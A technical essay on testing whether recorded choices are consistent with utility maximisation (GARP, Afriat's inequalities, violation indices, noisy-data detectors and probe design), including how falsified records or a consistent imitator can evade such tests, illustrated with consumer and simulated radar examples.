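*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds in an average-case analysis that a leader can still gain by learning from a fully strategic follower, contrary to what a well-known result about dynamic pricing suggests. This is compatible with the results above, because a leader can do worse by a constant amount per round than she would with full knowledge and still do better than if she had learned nothing.

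### Why consistency checks miss a consistent imitator

If an agent always maximises the same false utility function, that function explains its choices. The choices therefore pass any consistency check, no matter how many observations the observer collects or which probes it sets.

For example, an agent that really maximises √x + √y could shop as if it maximised log x + 3 log y, by spending a quarter of its money on the first good. With an income of 6, it would buy (1.5, 2.25) at prices (1,2) and (0.75, 4.5) at prices (2,1), instead of (4,1) and (1,4). These purchases satisfy GARP, as would any later ones that followed the same rule. The pretence lowers the agent's real utility from 3 to 2.72 in the first observation and from 3 to 2.99 in the second, but the observer could calculate this loss only by already knowing the real utility function.

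More sophisticated tests of the record fail for the same reason. An honest agent that really had the false objective would make the same choices, so any test that uses only the choices must flag both agents equally often. If it flags the imitator 90% of the time, it also flags the honest agent 90% of the time. Gan and colleagues make this point about their attacker, and Chen and colleagues describe such manipulation as almost impossible to detect in many cases. Tests for purposeful behaviour can't distinguish the two agents either, since both act with the same apparent purpose.

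The argument depends on the agent keeping to one false objective. If it switched back to its real preferences after the leader had finished learning, its later choices might contradict the earlier ones. Gan and colleagues assume that their attacker does not switch because the change would alert the defender. The follower that always plays left has no reason to switch once the leader plays top, because left is then its best response under both its false and real objectives.

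In work on radar, Pattanayak and colleagues find that an agent can also make its true objective harder to infer without imitating another type, while losing little performance.

The observer needs information from outside the record to catch an imitator. Suppose the leader in the first game learns from a reliable source that the follower prefers right when she plays bottom. A follower that always plays left must then be lying, and the leader can secure 2 instead of 1 by always playing bottom. But the follower could still pretend that the bottom right cell is worth only 0.01 to it, because that lie is consistent with everything the leader knows.

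## Checking consistency and measuring violations

An agent that keeps to one false objective passes every consistency test. But if an intruder edits purchase records carelessly, or the agent sometimes departs from its false objective, there may be no utility function that explains all the records. An analyst can check for this quickly, but measuring how serious a violation is and finding which records caused it are harder.

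### Testing exact data

An analyst who knows the prices and purchases exactly can test for GARP in four steps:

1. For every pair of observations, compute the cost difference aᵢⱼ = αᵢ·(βⱼ − βᵢ).
2. Mark the pair (i, j) if aᵢⱼ ≤ 0, meaning that the agent chose βᵢ when it could have afforded βⱼ.
3. Extend the marks to chains of preferences with Warshall's algorithm: take each observation k in turn, and mark (i, j) whenever (i, k) and (k, j) both have marks.
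4. Look for a marked pair (i, j) with aⱼᵢ < 0, which closes a cycle with a strict preference in it. The data violate GARP if there is such a pair and satisfy it otherwise.

Once the algorithm has processed the first k observations, the marks cover every chain whose intermediate links are among those k, so one pass through the observations is enough. Each of the N rounds checks N² pairs, for a total of N³ operations. For 100 observations, that is a million operations, which a computer can do almost instantly. Teo and Vohra mention a more sophisticated algorithm that needs only on the order of N²·⁵ operations.

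The third step matters because a set of choices can be inconsistent even when no two of them contradict each other. Suppose an agent buys one unit of good 1 at prices (2,1,3), one unit of good 2 at prices (3,2,1) and one unit of good 3 at prices (1,3,2). It passes up good 2 for good 1, good 3 for good 2, and good 1 for good 3, each time at half the price of the good it buys, so the inconsistency appears only when all three choices are considered together. Crawford and Tian (2026) point out in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that this can't happen with two goods, where comparing pairs of observations is enough.

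Alternatively, an analyst can solve Afriat's inequalities by linear programming, with 2N unknowns and N² constraints. Solvers can't handle the strict condition that every multiplier λₖ is positive. Relaxing it to λₖ ≥ 0 would let every dataset pass, because setting all multipliers to zero and all utility levels equal satisfies the inequalities. Krishnamurthy instead requires every multiplier to be at least 1. This doesn't change which datasets pass, since any valid solution can be scaled up until its smallest multiplier reaches 1.

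The linear program and Warshall's algorithm always agree on whether the data pass the consistency test. If the data pass, the linear program also produces a utility function. If the data fail, the analyst can use the marks from Warshall's algorithm to find the conflicting observations.

### A pair of choices that fails

Suppose an agent with an income of 6 picks (1,2.5) at prices (1,2) and (2.5,1) at prices (2,1).

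| | Cost of (1,2.5) | Cost of (2.5,1) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (1,2) | 6 (chosen) | 4.5 |
| At prices (2,1) | 4.5 | 6 (chosen) |

Both cost differences are −1.5, so each choice reveals a strict preference that the other contradicts. Afriat's inequalities become φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 1.5λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − 1.5λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1.5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive multipliers.

GARP is either satisfied or violated, so economists have developed several indices of how badly data violate it. According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), the most common is the Afriat efficiency index. This is the largest e for which the violations disappear when every budget is multiplied by e to work out what the agent could have afforded. In this example, e is 0.75. Each rejected bundle then costs exactly as much as the shrunken budget of 4.5, leaving two ties, which GARP allows.

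*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) explains that a score of e means some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above every bundle that costs less than e times as much. People often take the score to mean that the agent wasted at most a share 1 − e of its income, or 25% here. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), which uses another name for the same index, argues that the index is hard to interpret and can make an agent with less stable preferences look more rational.

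The Varian index shrinks each budget separately, by as little as possible in total. In the failing pair, it can leave the first budget unchanged and shrink the second to just under 0.75 of its size. At exactly 0.75, the second choice would still be weakly preferred to the first, while the first is strictly preferred to the second, which is a forbidden cycle. The average of the two factors therefore approaches 0.875 without reaching it.

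Two other indices discard part of the evidence. The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the records that is consistent, which is 1/2 here. *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016) introduced the minimum cost index, which discards comparisons instead of whole records. The cost of discarding a comparison is the amount the agent could have saved by buying the rejected bundle. Discarding either comparison in the failing pair costs 1.5, and dividing that by total spending of 12 gives an index of 0.125.

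The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency, as a share of the agent's spending. The agent paid 1.5 extra to have (1,2.5) instead of (2.5,1), and later paid 1.5 extra for the reverse. A trader who sold it both exchanges at those prices would end up 3 richer with the same goods as before. Dividing by the agent's total spending of 12 gives an index of 0.25. If there are several cycles, the index is usually averaged over all of them.

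| Index | What it finds | Value here | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | Largest common factor for all budgets | 0.75 | Fast |
| Varian | Smallest separate cuts to budgets | 0.875 (limit) | NP-hard |
| Houtman-Maks | Largest consistent share of records | 0.5 | NP-hard |
| Minimum cost | Cheapest comparisons to ignore | 0.125 | NP-hard |
| Mean money pump | Average profit per cycle | 0.25 | NP-hard |

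For the first three indices, 1 means no violation. For the other two it is 0.

### Computing the indices

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove that computing the Varian and Houtman-Maks indices is NP-hard. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always approximate the Houtman-Maks index to within a constant factor.

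A binary search computes the Afriat index exactly and quickly. As the efficiency level e varies, the result of the GARP test can change only when e passes the cost of some rejected bundle as a share of the budget. The algorithm sorts these shares, tests the middle one, discards the half that can't contain the index, and repeats. With 100 observations there are at most 9,900 shares, so about 14 GARP tests are enough.

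Data can have an Afriat index of 1 and still violate GARP (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026). Suppose an agent with an income of 6 buys (4,1) at prices (1,2) and (6,0) at prices (1,1). At the first prices (6,0) also costs 6, and at the second prices (4,1) costs only 5, so the choices violate GARP. But if the budgets shrink by any amount, the agent can no longer afford (6,0) at the first prices, and the violation disappears. The index is therefore 1, so the analyst should run the GARP test as well.

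*Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* (Shiozawa, 2015) proves that computing the minimum cost index is NP-hard by showing that a method for computing it could also solve a known problem, removing as few arrows as possible from a network to leave no cycles. Approximation algorithms for that problem therefore also work for the index. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and general-purpose solvers often do much better. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) notes that these solvers are typically very fast at computing the Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices and an averaged version of Varian's index.

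The mean money pump index is hard to compute because there are so many cycles. With 25 observations, there are over a trillion possible cycles of length 10 alone. Kader's method estimates the mean from random orderings of the observations. Each ordering of n observations supplies (n − 1)² cycles. These are all the runs of two or more consecutive observations, each closed by a step back to its start, and all the pairs of non-adjacent observations. A given long cycle appears in fewer orderings than a given short one, so the method weights each cycle by the inverse of how often it appears.

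Kader applied this to the 396 households in a scanner dataset whose purchases violated GARP. The estimates took seconds to compute and agreed closely with an older shortcut that uses only cycles of up to four observations. This agreement may be weak evidence of accuracy, because a modest sample could miss the long violations that the shortcut leaves out. A long cycle counts as a violation only if the agent could have afforded the rejected bundle at every step, and such cycles may be rare among all possible cycles.

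### Finding the false records

Mononen (2023), in *Computing and comparing measures of rationality*, observes that it is unclear which index to use. The choice can matter a great deal for finding falsified records. Suppose an agent that maximises √x + √y makes three purchases with an income of 6, and an intruder replaces the third, (1.25, 11.25), with (4.9, 0.3).

| | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (4.5,0.5) | Cost of (4.9,0.3) |
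|---|---|---|---|
| At prices (1,2) | 6 (chosen) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| At prices (1,3) | 7 | 6 (chosen) | 5.8 |
| At prices (1.2,0.4) | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6 (false record) |

The false purchase record conflicts with both honest ones, which do not conflict with each other. It is the only record whose removal makes the other two consistent, so removing the fewest records, as the Houtman-Maks index does, correctly identifies the false one.

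The Varian index attributes the conflicts to the two honest records because cutting the first budget by just over 0.5 and the second by just over 0.2 removes the conflicts with a total cut of about 0.7, while cutting only the third budget would take just over 0.8. The minimum cost index also ignores comparisons from the two honest purchases, because ignoring them costs less. The Afriat index is about 0.917 and does not single out any record.

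The Houtman-Maks index suits an adversary who can falsify only a few records but can change them by any amount. If the agent maximises a fixed utility function and the other records are accurate, deleting the false records leaves a consistent set, so the smallest number of deletions that restores consistency can't exceed the number of false records. In the example, this proves that at least one record is false, but not which one. The third purchase could be genuine and the first two false, so this result is weak grounds for deleting the third record.

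When few records are false, the index is also easy to compute by brute force. With 100 records, checking every way of deleting one or two takes 5,050 GARP tests.

The Varian index is more useful when every record may be slightly wrong. *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) compares such indices to regression residuals because they give a number for each observation. It applies them to the purchases of 38 long-term hospital patients over seven weeks, in an experiment that halved or doubled the prices of some goods.

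Nine patients violated GARP. For one of them, a simple version of the index gave scores of 0.97, 0.70 and 0.73 to three weeks. A refined version showed that shrinking the budget by 3% in the first of those weeks was enough to remove the violation, so the two weeks with the lowest scores needed no adjustment. An analyst using the simple version to look for tampering could easily have blamed the wrong weeks.

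### Power against random choice

Passing GARP means little if almost any set of choices would pass. The two-observation example and the failing example have the same budgets, and an agent that picks a point uniformly at random on each budget line passes with probability 8/9. At prices (1,2) the agent can buy between 0 and 6 units of the first good, and its bundle is affordable at prices (2,1) only if it buys at most 2, which has probability 1/3. By symmetry, the bundle it picks at prices (2,1) is affordable at prices (1,2) with probability 1/3. A violation requires both, so its probability is 1/9.

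According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), the idea of using random consumers as a benchmark for the test goes back to Becker in 1962, and Bronars used it in 1987 to measure power. In Bronars's method, the analyst keeps the actual budgets, draws a random bundle on each budget line, tests the simulated dataset for GARP, and repeats this many times. The share of simulated datasets that fail is the power of the test against random choice.

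Power depends on where the budget lines cross. If one budget contains the other, no pair of choices on the two lines can violate GARP strictly, so the power is zero. For prices (1,r) and (r,1) and equal incomes, a random agent fails with probability 1/(1 + r)². This probability is 1/36 for r = 5 and rises towards 1/4 as r approaches 1.

Similar prices therefore make violations more common but smaller. With r = 1.1, the random agent fails 23% of the time, but its Afriat index cannot fall below 0.91, so small errors in the data could hide a real violation or create a false one.

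More observations make the consistency check better at detecting random purchases, even if they repeat the same budgets. If the agent makes m independent random purchases at each of the two price lists, it fails the check with probability (1 − (2/3)ᵐ)², which is 31% for m = 2, 75% for m = 5 and 97% for m = 10.

GARP is easier to satisfy when there are more goods. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of observations, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that price ratios stay within bounds and that relative prices keep varying.

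In any cycle, the agent rejected at least one bundle when prices, averaged across goods and relative to income, were higher than when it bought that bundle. It could have afforded the bundle at those higher prices only if the bundle was weighted heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap at the time. Random spending spread over many goods rarely produces such a bundle.

Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with prices about as varied as in household shopping data. With ten observations, more than 90% of random choices satisfied GARP once there were nine goods. With 50 observations, the share still reached 95% by 20 goods.

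Choosing each new budget so that the agent can just afford its previous bundle made the consistency test worse at detecting random choices. With 20 observations of ten goods, random choices passed 97% of the time under this design, compared with 77% when the simulation drew prices at random. Extreme relative prices can shift the next budget so far in or out that it hardly crosses the others.

An analyst can regain power by assuming that the agent values groups of goods separately. With 24 goods and ten observations, random choices pass GARP 99.96% of the time. If the choices must also satisfy GARP within each of six groups of four goods, at most 7% pass. But the grouped test checks a stronger hypothesis, so a perfectly consistent agent whose preferences don't divide into those groups could fail.

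A test with high power against random choice can still have low power against tampering. In the two-observation example, the test has zero power against an intruder who replaces (1,4) with another bundle on the same budget line. No such replacement can cause a violation, because (4,1) was too expensive at those prices for any bundle on that line to be revealed preferred to it. In the three-record example, a false third purchase picked uniformly at random along its budget line would cause a violation only 4% of the time.

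### Setting a threshold

Many analysts accept data that fail GARP by a small amount. Varian used a 95% efficiency cut-off, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", and found that about 98% of the hospital patients' choices met it.

A fixed cut-off for the Afriat index does not account for how easily random choices can reach it on the given budgets. With one purchase at each of the two price lists in the failing example, a random agent scores at least 0.95 in 91% of cases. With ten purchases at each, the share falls to 5.6%. A score of 0.95 is therefore very weak evidence of purposeful choice in the first case and fairly good evidence in the second.

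Bronars's simulations can supply a better cut-off, such as the score that only, say, 5% of random agents would reach on the same budgets. If no such score exists, the dataset is too small or its budgets make the test too easy to pass. The failing example has this problem, since 89% of random agents score a perfect 1.

The simulations also help interpret a low score. Only one random agent in 36 would score 0.75 or less on those two budgets. The failing pair is therefore less consistent than random choices usually are, which is a reason to look for a systematic cause.

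Tolerating errors lowers the power of a test. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) applied Bronars's method to tests of whether people make related decisions separately or together. Random choices would pass one of these tests 9.1% of the time with no errors allowed, 25.6% with one and 40.5% with two. Requiring choices to pass the whole group of related tests reduced the figures to 0.05%, 0.4% and 1.4%.

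A cut-off based on random agents controls how often random agents pass, but not how often an honest agent fails because of an occasional slip, since that depends on how the slips arise. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* treats individual observations as random and allows some chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, which also makes its tests easier to compute.

### Other causes of failure

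A violation of GARP proves only that the recorded choices could not have come from maximising a fixed utility function over the recorded goods within the recorded budgets. This can happen for several reasons that don't involve a corrupted utility or a malicious agent.

A violation may occur because the agent made a mistake or a clerk recorded a purchase wrongly. In the hospital experiment, the original researchers reported that for at least five of the patients, an error of a single token (the ward's currency) could account for a violation. Small violations like these are weak evidence of tampering. But a large violation can also be accidental, since a misplaced decimal point can distort the data as much as forgery can.

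Changed tastes can explain the failing pair exactly. An agent that maximises log x + 5 log y spends a sixth of its income on the first good and buys (1, 2.5) at prices (1, 2). If it later maximises 5 log x + log y, it buys (2.5, 1) at prices (2, 1). An analyst who suspects a change can split the records by date and test each part. However, the test is easier to pass with fewer observations, so two passes are only modest evidence that tastes changed.

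The records may also leave out a good. Suppose the agent in the failing pair also bought one unit of a third good at a price of 2 in the first observation, and two units at a price of 1 in the second. It then spent 8 in total in the first observation. The full second bundle would have cost 8.5 at the first observation's prices, so the agent couldn't have afforded it, and the violation disappears.

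van Bruggen and Heufer (2017), in *Afriat in the Lab*, cite a result of Varian's that GARP is testable only if the analyst observes all the goods and prices. Typical consumer datasets fall short of this. Laboratory experiments do too, because participants may adjust what they buy afterwards. But van Bruggen and Heufer show that the test remains valid in the laboratory as long as prices and wealth outside it stay the same during the experiment.

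Finally, the analyst may have the wrong budget. If a shop limited customers to two units of the first good when prices were (1,2), the agent could not have bought (2.5,1), so choosing (1,2.5) would not reveal a preference between the two. An analyst who knows about the limit can account for it by counting a bundle as available only if it satisfies every constraint. Otherwise the data will fail GARP even though the agent is honest and its purchases were recorded correctly.

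## Testing choices observed with noise

A slightly inaccurate record of choices can fail GARP even if the agent maximises a utility function. Suppose an agent wants two goods only in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. With an income of 6, it buys (2,2) at prices (1,2) and again at prices (2,1), which satisfies GARP. If the observer measures the second purchase as (2.1,1.9), the data violate GARP, because each recorded bundle was chosen when the other cost less.

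| | Cost of (2,2) | Cost of (2.1,1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (1,2) | 6 (chosen) | 5.9 |
| At prices (2,1) | 6 | 6.1 (as measured) |

Each recorded choice now costs 0.1 more than the other bundle, so each reveals a strict preference that the other contradicts.

If every recorded amount has an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation, this agent's record fails GARP 10% of the time, however small the errors are. The true cost differences are exactly zero, so even a tiny error can make them positive or negative. The record of the agent that buys (4,1) and (1,4) is much less likely to fail, because it does so only if errors lower both cost differences by more than 3.

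Longer records of choices contain more comparisons that noise can distort. In *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2018) simulated households that all followed a model of consistent choice over time, then added measurement error. The exact test for that model wrongly rejected 79.4% of the households.

### The smallest relaxation

Krishnamurthy gives a detector that allows for noise and tests the hypothesis that the agent maximises some utility function. Rejecting this hypothesis when it is true is a Type I error, and accepting it when it is false is a Type II error.

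Write āₖₛ = αₖ·(β̄ₛ − β̄ₖ) for the cost difference between two measured responses. The detector adds the same amount T, which cannot be negative, to every cost difference and checks whether Afriat's inequalities then have a solution:

φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ(āₖₛ + T).

The test statistic T* is the smallest T for which the inequalities have a solution or, if there is no smallest, the limit that such values of T approach from above. In the shoe example, T* is 0.1, which raises both cost differences from −0.1 to 0 and leaves two ties, which the inequalities allow.

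The multiplier λₖ and T are both unknown and appear as a product, so finding T* is not a linear program. For a fixed T, however, the inequalities are linear in the remaining unknowns. If they have a solution for one value of T, they also have one for every larger value. The analyst can therefore find T* with a line search that repeatedly halves the range containing it.

A line search can also use GARP tests instead of linear programs. A cycle stops violating GARP once T raises its largest cost difference above zero, so T* is either zero or the size of one of the negative cost differences. With 20 observations there are 380 cost differences, and a binary search through them takes about nine GARP tests.

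The detector then compares T* with the largest effect that noise could have had on a cost difference,

M = max over k ≠ s of αₖ·(εₖ − εₛ).

The analyst doesn't know the actual noise, and therefore doesn't know M, but can simulate its distribution:

1. Draw noise vectors for all the observations from their joint distribution and compute M. Repeat this many times.
2. Compute T* from the measured responses.
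3. Find the share of the simulated values of M that are at least as large as T*.
4. Reject the hypothesis if this share is no larger than the chosen significance level γ, such as 5%.

If the errors in the shoe example are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, M is at least 0.1 in about 52% of simulations, so the detector accepts the agent as a maximiser. It would reject the agent at the 5% level only if T* were above 0.31.

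### Why the Type I error stays below the chosen level

Each true cost difference is the measured one plus a noise term:

aₖₛ = āₖₛ + αₖ·(εₖ − εₛ) ≤ āₖₛ + M.

If the agent maximises a utility function, there are levels φ and positive multipliers λ such that φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖaₖₛ for every pair. These inequalities remain true if we replace aₖₛ with the larger quantity āₖₛ + M. So they have a solution when T = M, and since T* is the smallest such T, T* is at most M.

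The detector rejects only if T* is so large that M reaches it with probability at most γ. For a true maximiser, M is at least T*, so whenever the detector rejects, M lies in the top γ of its distribution. This happens with probability at most γ, which proves the bound.

The monograph's version of this proof has a small gap because M can be negative, as it is 10% of the time in the shoe example, but T cannot. When M is negative, T* is zero for a true maximiser, so the analyst should count negative values of M as zero. The detector then never rejects a record with T* = 0.

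The bound holds for any number of observations, but it relies on the simulation drawing from the right distribution. A limited number of draws also adds some error. With 1,000 draws, an estimated share near 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, tried to avoid the simulation when the noise is independent and standard normal. They proved that

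P(M ≥ T) ≥ 1 − Πₖ(1 − qₖ), where

qₖ = √(2/π) · σₖ exp(−T²/2σₖ²) / ( T + √(T² + 4σₖ²) ) and σₖ² = 2‖αₖ‖².

Each qₖ is a lower bound on the probability that one particular noise term for observation k reaches T. The suggested test rejects the hypothesis when T* exceeds the value of T at which the right-hand side equals γ.

This is backwards, because a lower bound on a probability can't show that the probability is small. With 20 observations at identical prices, M exceeds their 5% threshold about 36% of the time. Without a simulation, the formula can justify acceptance but not rejection, because if the right-hand side is above γ at T*, the true probability is too.

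### A small T does not prove maximisation

Krishnamurthy also claims the converse, that an agent must be a maximiser if T* is no larger than M, but two observations are enough to refute this. Suppose an agent buys (2,2) at prices (1,2) and (2.01,1.99) at prices (2,1). Each purchase costs 0.01 more than the other bundle would have, so both cost differences are −0.01 and the true choices violate GARP.

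Suppose the observer measures the first purchase correctly but records the second as about (2.04,2.22). The measured cost differences are then 0.49 and −0.31. Because one is positive, the measured data no longer contain a cycle, so they satisfy GARP and T* is 0. The noise terms are −0.5 and 0.3, so M is 0.3. T* is therefore smaller than M even though the agent is not a maximiser.

The monograph proves that maximisation implies T* ≤ M but states the converse without deriving it. Getting from the measured data back to the true data would require āₖₛ + M to be no larger than aₖₛ for every pair. But M is the largest noise term, so āₖₛ + M is at least as large as aₖₛ. The same error appears in the radar paper by Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

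The Type I bound still holds because the proof above uses only the first implication. The monograph's own proof relies on the supposed equivalence, treating "the agent is a maximiser" and "T* is no larger than M" as the same event.

### How cautious the detector is

Krishnamurthy calls the Type I bound tight, meaning that T* gives no more false rejections than any other statistic between T* and M. The detector can still reject honest agents far less than 5% of the time. In the shoe example, with normal noise of any size, it rejects them less than once in a billion records.

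This is because the detector compares the smaller of the two violations with the larger of the two noise terms. At these prices, an error that increases one violation usually decreases the other, so both are extremely unlikely to be large.

The same caution makes the detector miss real violations. Consider the agent from the previous section that buys (1,2.5) at prices (1,2) and (2.5,1) at prices (2,1), each time spending 1.5 more than the other bundle would have cost. For independent normal errors in all four amounts and a significance level of 5%, the results are:

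| Standard deviation of each error | T* needed to reject | Chance of rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 1.5% |

With errors of 0.3, the detector almost always accepts an agent that overspends by a quarter of its income on both purchases.

### When the noise is in the probes

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also adapt the detector to noisy probes. If the observer measures ᾱₖ = αₖ + ζₖ and sees the responses exactly, the relevant noise terms are ζₖ·(βₖ − βₛ). The same proof works if ζₖ is independent of the responses.

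They treat this as equivalent to a case where the observer knows the true probe and the agent sees a noisy version. But if noise makes a good look expensive to the agent, the agent buys less of it, so its responses depend on the noise. A simulation that draws new noise while holding the responses fixed therefore uses the wrong distribution for M, and the proof does not apply.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not analyse the detector when both the probes and the responses are noisy. One difficulty is that the error from the noisy probes then depends on the true responses, which the observer no longer sees.

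### Choosing probes that expose non-maximisers

The significance level limits Type I errors but not Type II errors. An observer who can set the probes can try to reduce Type II errors by choosing ones at which a non-maximiser's responses are likely to violate GARP clearly. Krishnamurthy formulates this as minimising J(α), the probability that the detector accepts an agent whose true responses to the probes α violate GARP.

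J has no formula, so the observer has to estimate it for a given set of probes by simulating a non-maximiser's responses, adding noise, running the detector and counting how often it accepts. The distribution of M also depends on the probes, so the observer has to simulate it again for each new set. This preserves the Type I bound for each fixed set of probes.

Krishnamurthy searches for better probes with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). In each iteration, the algorithm draws a random sign Δ(j), +1 or −1, for every entry j of the probes. It estimates J twice, once after moving every entry by a small amount ω in the direction of its sign and once after moving every entry the opposite way. The estimated slope for entry j is

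( Ĵ(α + ωΔ) − Ĵ(α − ωΔ) ) / ( 2ωΔ(j) ).

The difference between the two estimates of J reflects changes in all the entries at once. But the signs of those changes are independent, so when the algorithm estimates the slope for one entry, the effects of the others cancel out on average, to a first approximation. The algorithm then moves every entry a short way in the direction estimated to reduce J, and repeats. With 20 observations and three numbers in each probe, estimating the slopes of the 60 entries one at a time would take 120 estimates of J per iteration, while SPSA takes two.

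If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the algorithm converges with probability one to a local stationary point, where small changes to the probes have no first-order effect on J. These probes may not be the best ones, because J need not be convex and may have several local minima. Starting from several different sets of probes may help but does not guarantee a global minimum.

The observer also has to limit how small the probes can be. If an agent has a fixed budget of 1 and all prices halve, it can buy twice as much of everything, so the same amount of measurement noise matters half as much. An unrestricted search would therefore tend to favour tiny probes, which may be impossible to use in practice. The algorithm in the monograph does not include such a limit.

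A more basic difficulty is that J depends on how non-maximisers behave. The observer can predict very little about an agent's behaviour just from knowing that it doesn't maximise a utility function. The observer can't estimate J from the real agent either, because the observer doesn't know whether that agent is a maximiser. So the observer must assume a model of non-maximisers, and the resulting probes may not work well against non-maximisers that behave differently.

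### Error rates for a simulated radar

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated radar that divides its time among three targets in each of 20 periods. The observer measured each share of time with independent normal noise. The first experiment used randomly chosen probes. When the noise was small, the detector easily distinguished a maximising radar from one that chose its shares at random. As the noise grew, the detector accepted the random radar as a maximiser more often.

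They then optimised the probes for a noise standard deviation of 0.1, which is large for a share of time. Their non-maximiser had a utility function in every period, but its weights on the three targets changed at random from one period to the next. The significance level was 5%.

With the initial random probes, the Type II error was about 1, so the detector accepted nearly every non-maximiser as a maximiser. After 200 iterations of SPSA, the error had fallen to about 0.2. Each error rate is an estimate from 100 trials, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points at a rate of 0.2, so the improvement is much too large to be due to chance.

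The choice of probes clearly matters, but the figure of 0.2 applies only to this kind of non-maximiser. A radar that used one set of weights for ten periods and another for the next ten would also fail to maximise a single utility function. Its choices would probably contradict each other less often, and the probes were not tuned to detect it.

### Tests from econometrics

Krishnamurthy and colleagues base their detector on earlier tests by Fleissig and Whitney (2005) and by Jones and Edgerton (2009). Both tests come from econometric research on whether measurement error could explain violations of revealed preference.

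A common approach is to find the smallest changes to the recorded purchases that would make them consistent. The size of these changes measures how far the record is from consistency, but turning it into a test with a known Type I error requires knowing how large the measurement errors tend to be. Aguiar and Kashaev note that Varian's 1985 test requires the distribution of these errors, as Krishnamurthy's detector does.

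Their own test assumes much less. It uses records from many consumers, who may have different utility functions, and requires only that some average of the errors is zero, such as the average error in each quantity. The errors may depend on the true purchases and on each other. Without any assumption about average errors, the test would have no power, because some set of errors can always make the records consistent.

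The test asks whether a single assumption about averages and the consistency of every consumer can both be true:

1. For each consumer, simulate possible errors and keep those that would make the corrected record satisfy Afriat's inequalities.
2. Give the remaining errors exponential weights, and adjust the weights so that the average error over all consumers comes as close to zero as possible.
3. Measure how far the average still is from zero, allowing for sampling variation, and compare this with a chi-squared critical value.

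The second step relies on a result by Schennach (2014). If any distribution of errors can satisfy the conditions, at least approximately, then one with exponential weights can too. The analyst therefore searches over only one number for each average instead of all possible distributions.

Suppose half of a population buys (2.1,1.95) at prices (1,2) and (3,0) at prices (2,1), while the other half buys (0,3) and (1.95,2.1) at those prices. Everyone spends 6 each time and satisfies GARP. Suppose also that the data record the average purchase for everybody, which is (1.05,2.475) at the first prices and (2.475,1.05) at the second. Every record then violates GARP and fails the exact test, but the errors average zero across the population. A test that assumes only that the errors average zero should not reject this population.

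The test can still reject more extreme records. If everyone is recorded as buying (0,3) and then (3,0), errors that average zero cannot explain the data. A consistent consumer who spends 6 must buy at least 2 units of the first good at prices (1,2) or at least 2 units of the second good at prices (2,1). The averages of these two quantities across consumers must therefore add up to at least 2, but in these records both are zero.

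Aguiar and Kashaev prove that the Type I error of their test is at most the chosen level as the number of consumers grows, and that its power approaches 1 under some further conditions. Krishnamurthy's bound holds for a single agent with a fixed number of observations. Aguiar and Kashaev's test assumes less about the errors but needs many independent consumers. Its result applies to the whole population and does not identify which consumers are inconsistent.

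They applied the new test to Spanish households observed over four quarters, to check a model in which households discount the future at a constant rate. The exact test rejected the model for 84.3% of the 185 single people and 89.8% of the 2,004 couples. Under the assumption that total spending was correct on average, the new test did not reject the model for single people (p = 0.17) but clearly rejected it for couples (p < 10⁻¹²).

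Part of this contrast may come from the sample sizes, since there were more than ten times as many couples. In simulations with 2,000 households that violated the model, the test rejected the model at least 72% of the time. The test could easily have less power with 185 households, so the result for single people only modestly supports the model.

The result also depends on which errors are assumed to average zero. Aguiar and Kashaev strongly rejected the model when they made this assumption about errors in quantities instead of errors in total spending. They defend the assumption about spending with studies from Denmark and Sweden in which average spending in surveys matched official registers, but no such comparison exists for the Spanish survey.

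In a second application, 154 people each made 50 choices in a laboratory, and only 13% passed the exact test for maximising a fixed utility function. The new test did not reject utility maximisation under the assumption that people misread prices without bias, but strongly rejected it under the assumption that their only errors were unbiased slips in selecting purchases. With misread prices, the test statistic was 18 against a critical value of 180. A statistic this low may mean that almost any choices would pass if people can misread prices freely, in which case passing is weak evidence that they were maximising utility.

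### When an adversary chooses the errors

An adversary can make an honest agent fail the detector by changing one record. If the noise in the shoe example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the detector rejects when T* is above 0.62. Changing the second record from (2,2) to (2.63,1.37) makes both cost differences −0.63, which is enough to cause a rejection. Random noise would cause this rejection less than once in a billion times, but that probability doesn't apply if an adversary chose the error.

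The inequality T* ≤ M still holds for a true maximiser, since it does not depend on where the errors come from. But the simulation fails, because M no longer has the distribution the analyst assumed.

If the analyst knows a limit on the size of the changes, the inequality gives a guarantee that does not depend on probabilities. Suppose an adversary can change each recorded amount by at most 0.1. At prices (1,2) or (2,1), no noise term can exceed 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so a detector that rejects only when T* is above 0.6 will never reject a true maximiser, even if the adversary has seen all the data. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who can change a few records by any amount. The Houtman-Maks index is better suited to that case.

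An adversary can also easily hide a violation. The agent that buys (1,2.5) and (2.5,1) fails GARP badly, but the record passes if an adversary replaces the second purchase with (1.9,2.2). T* is then 0, so the detector accepts the record at every significance level.

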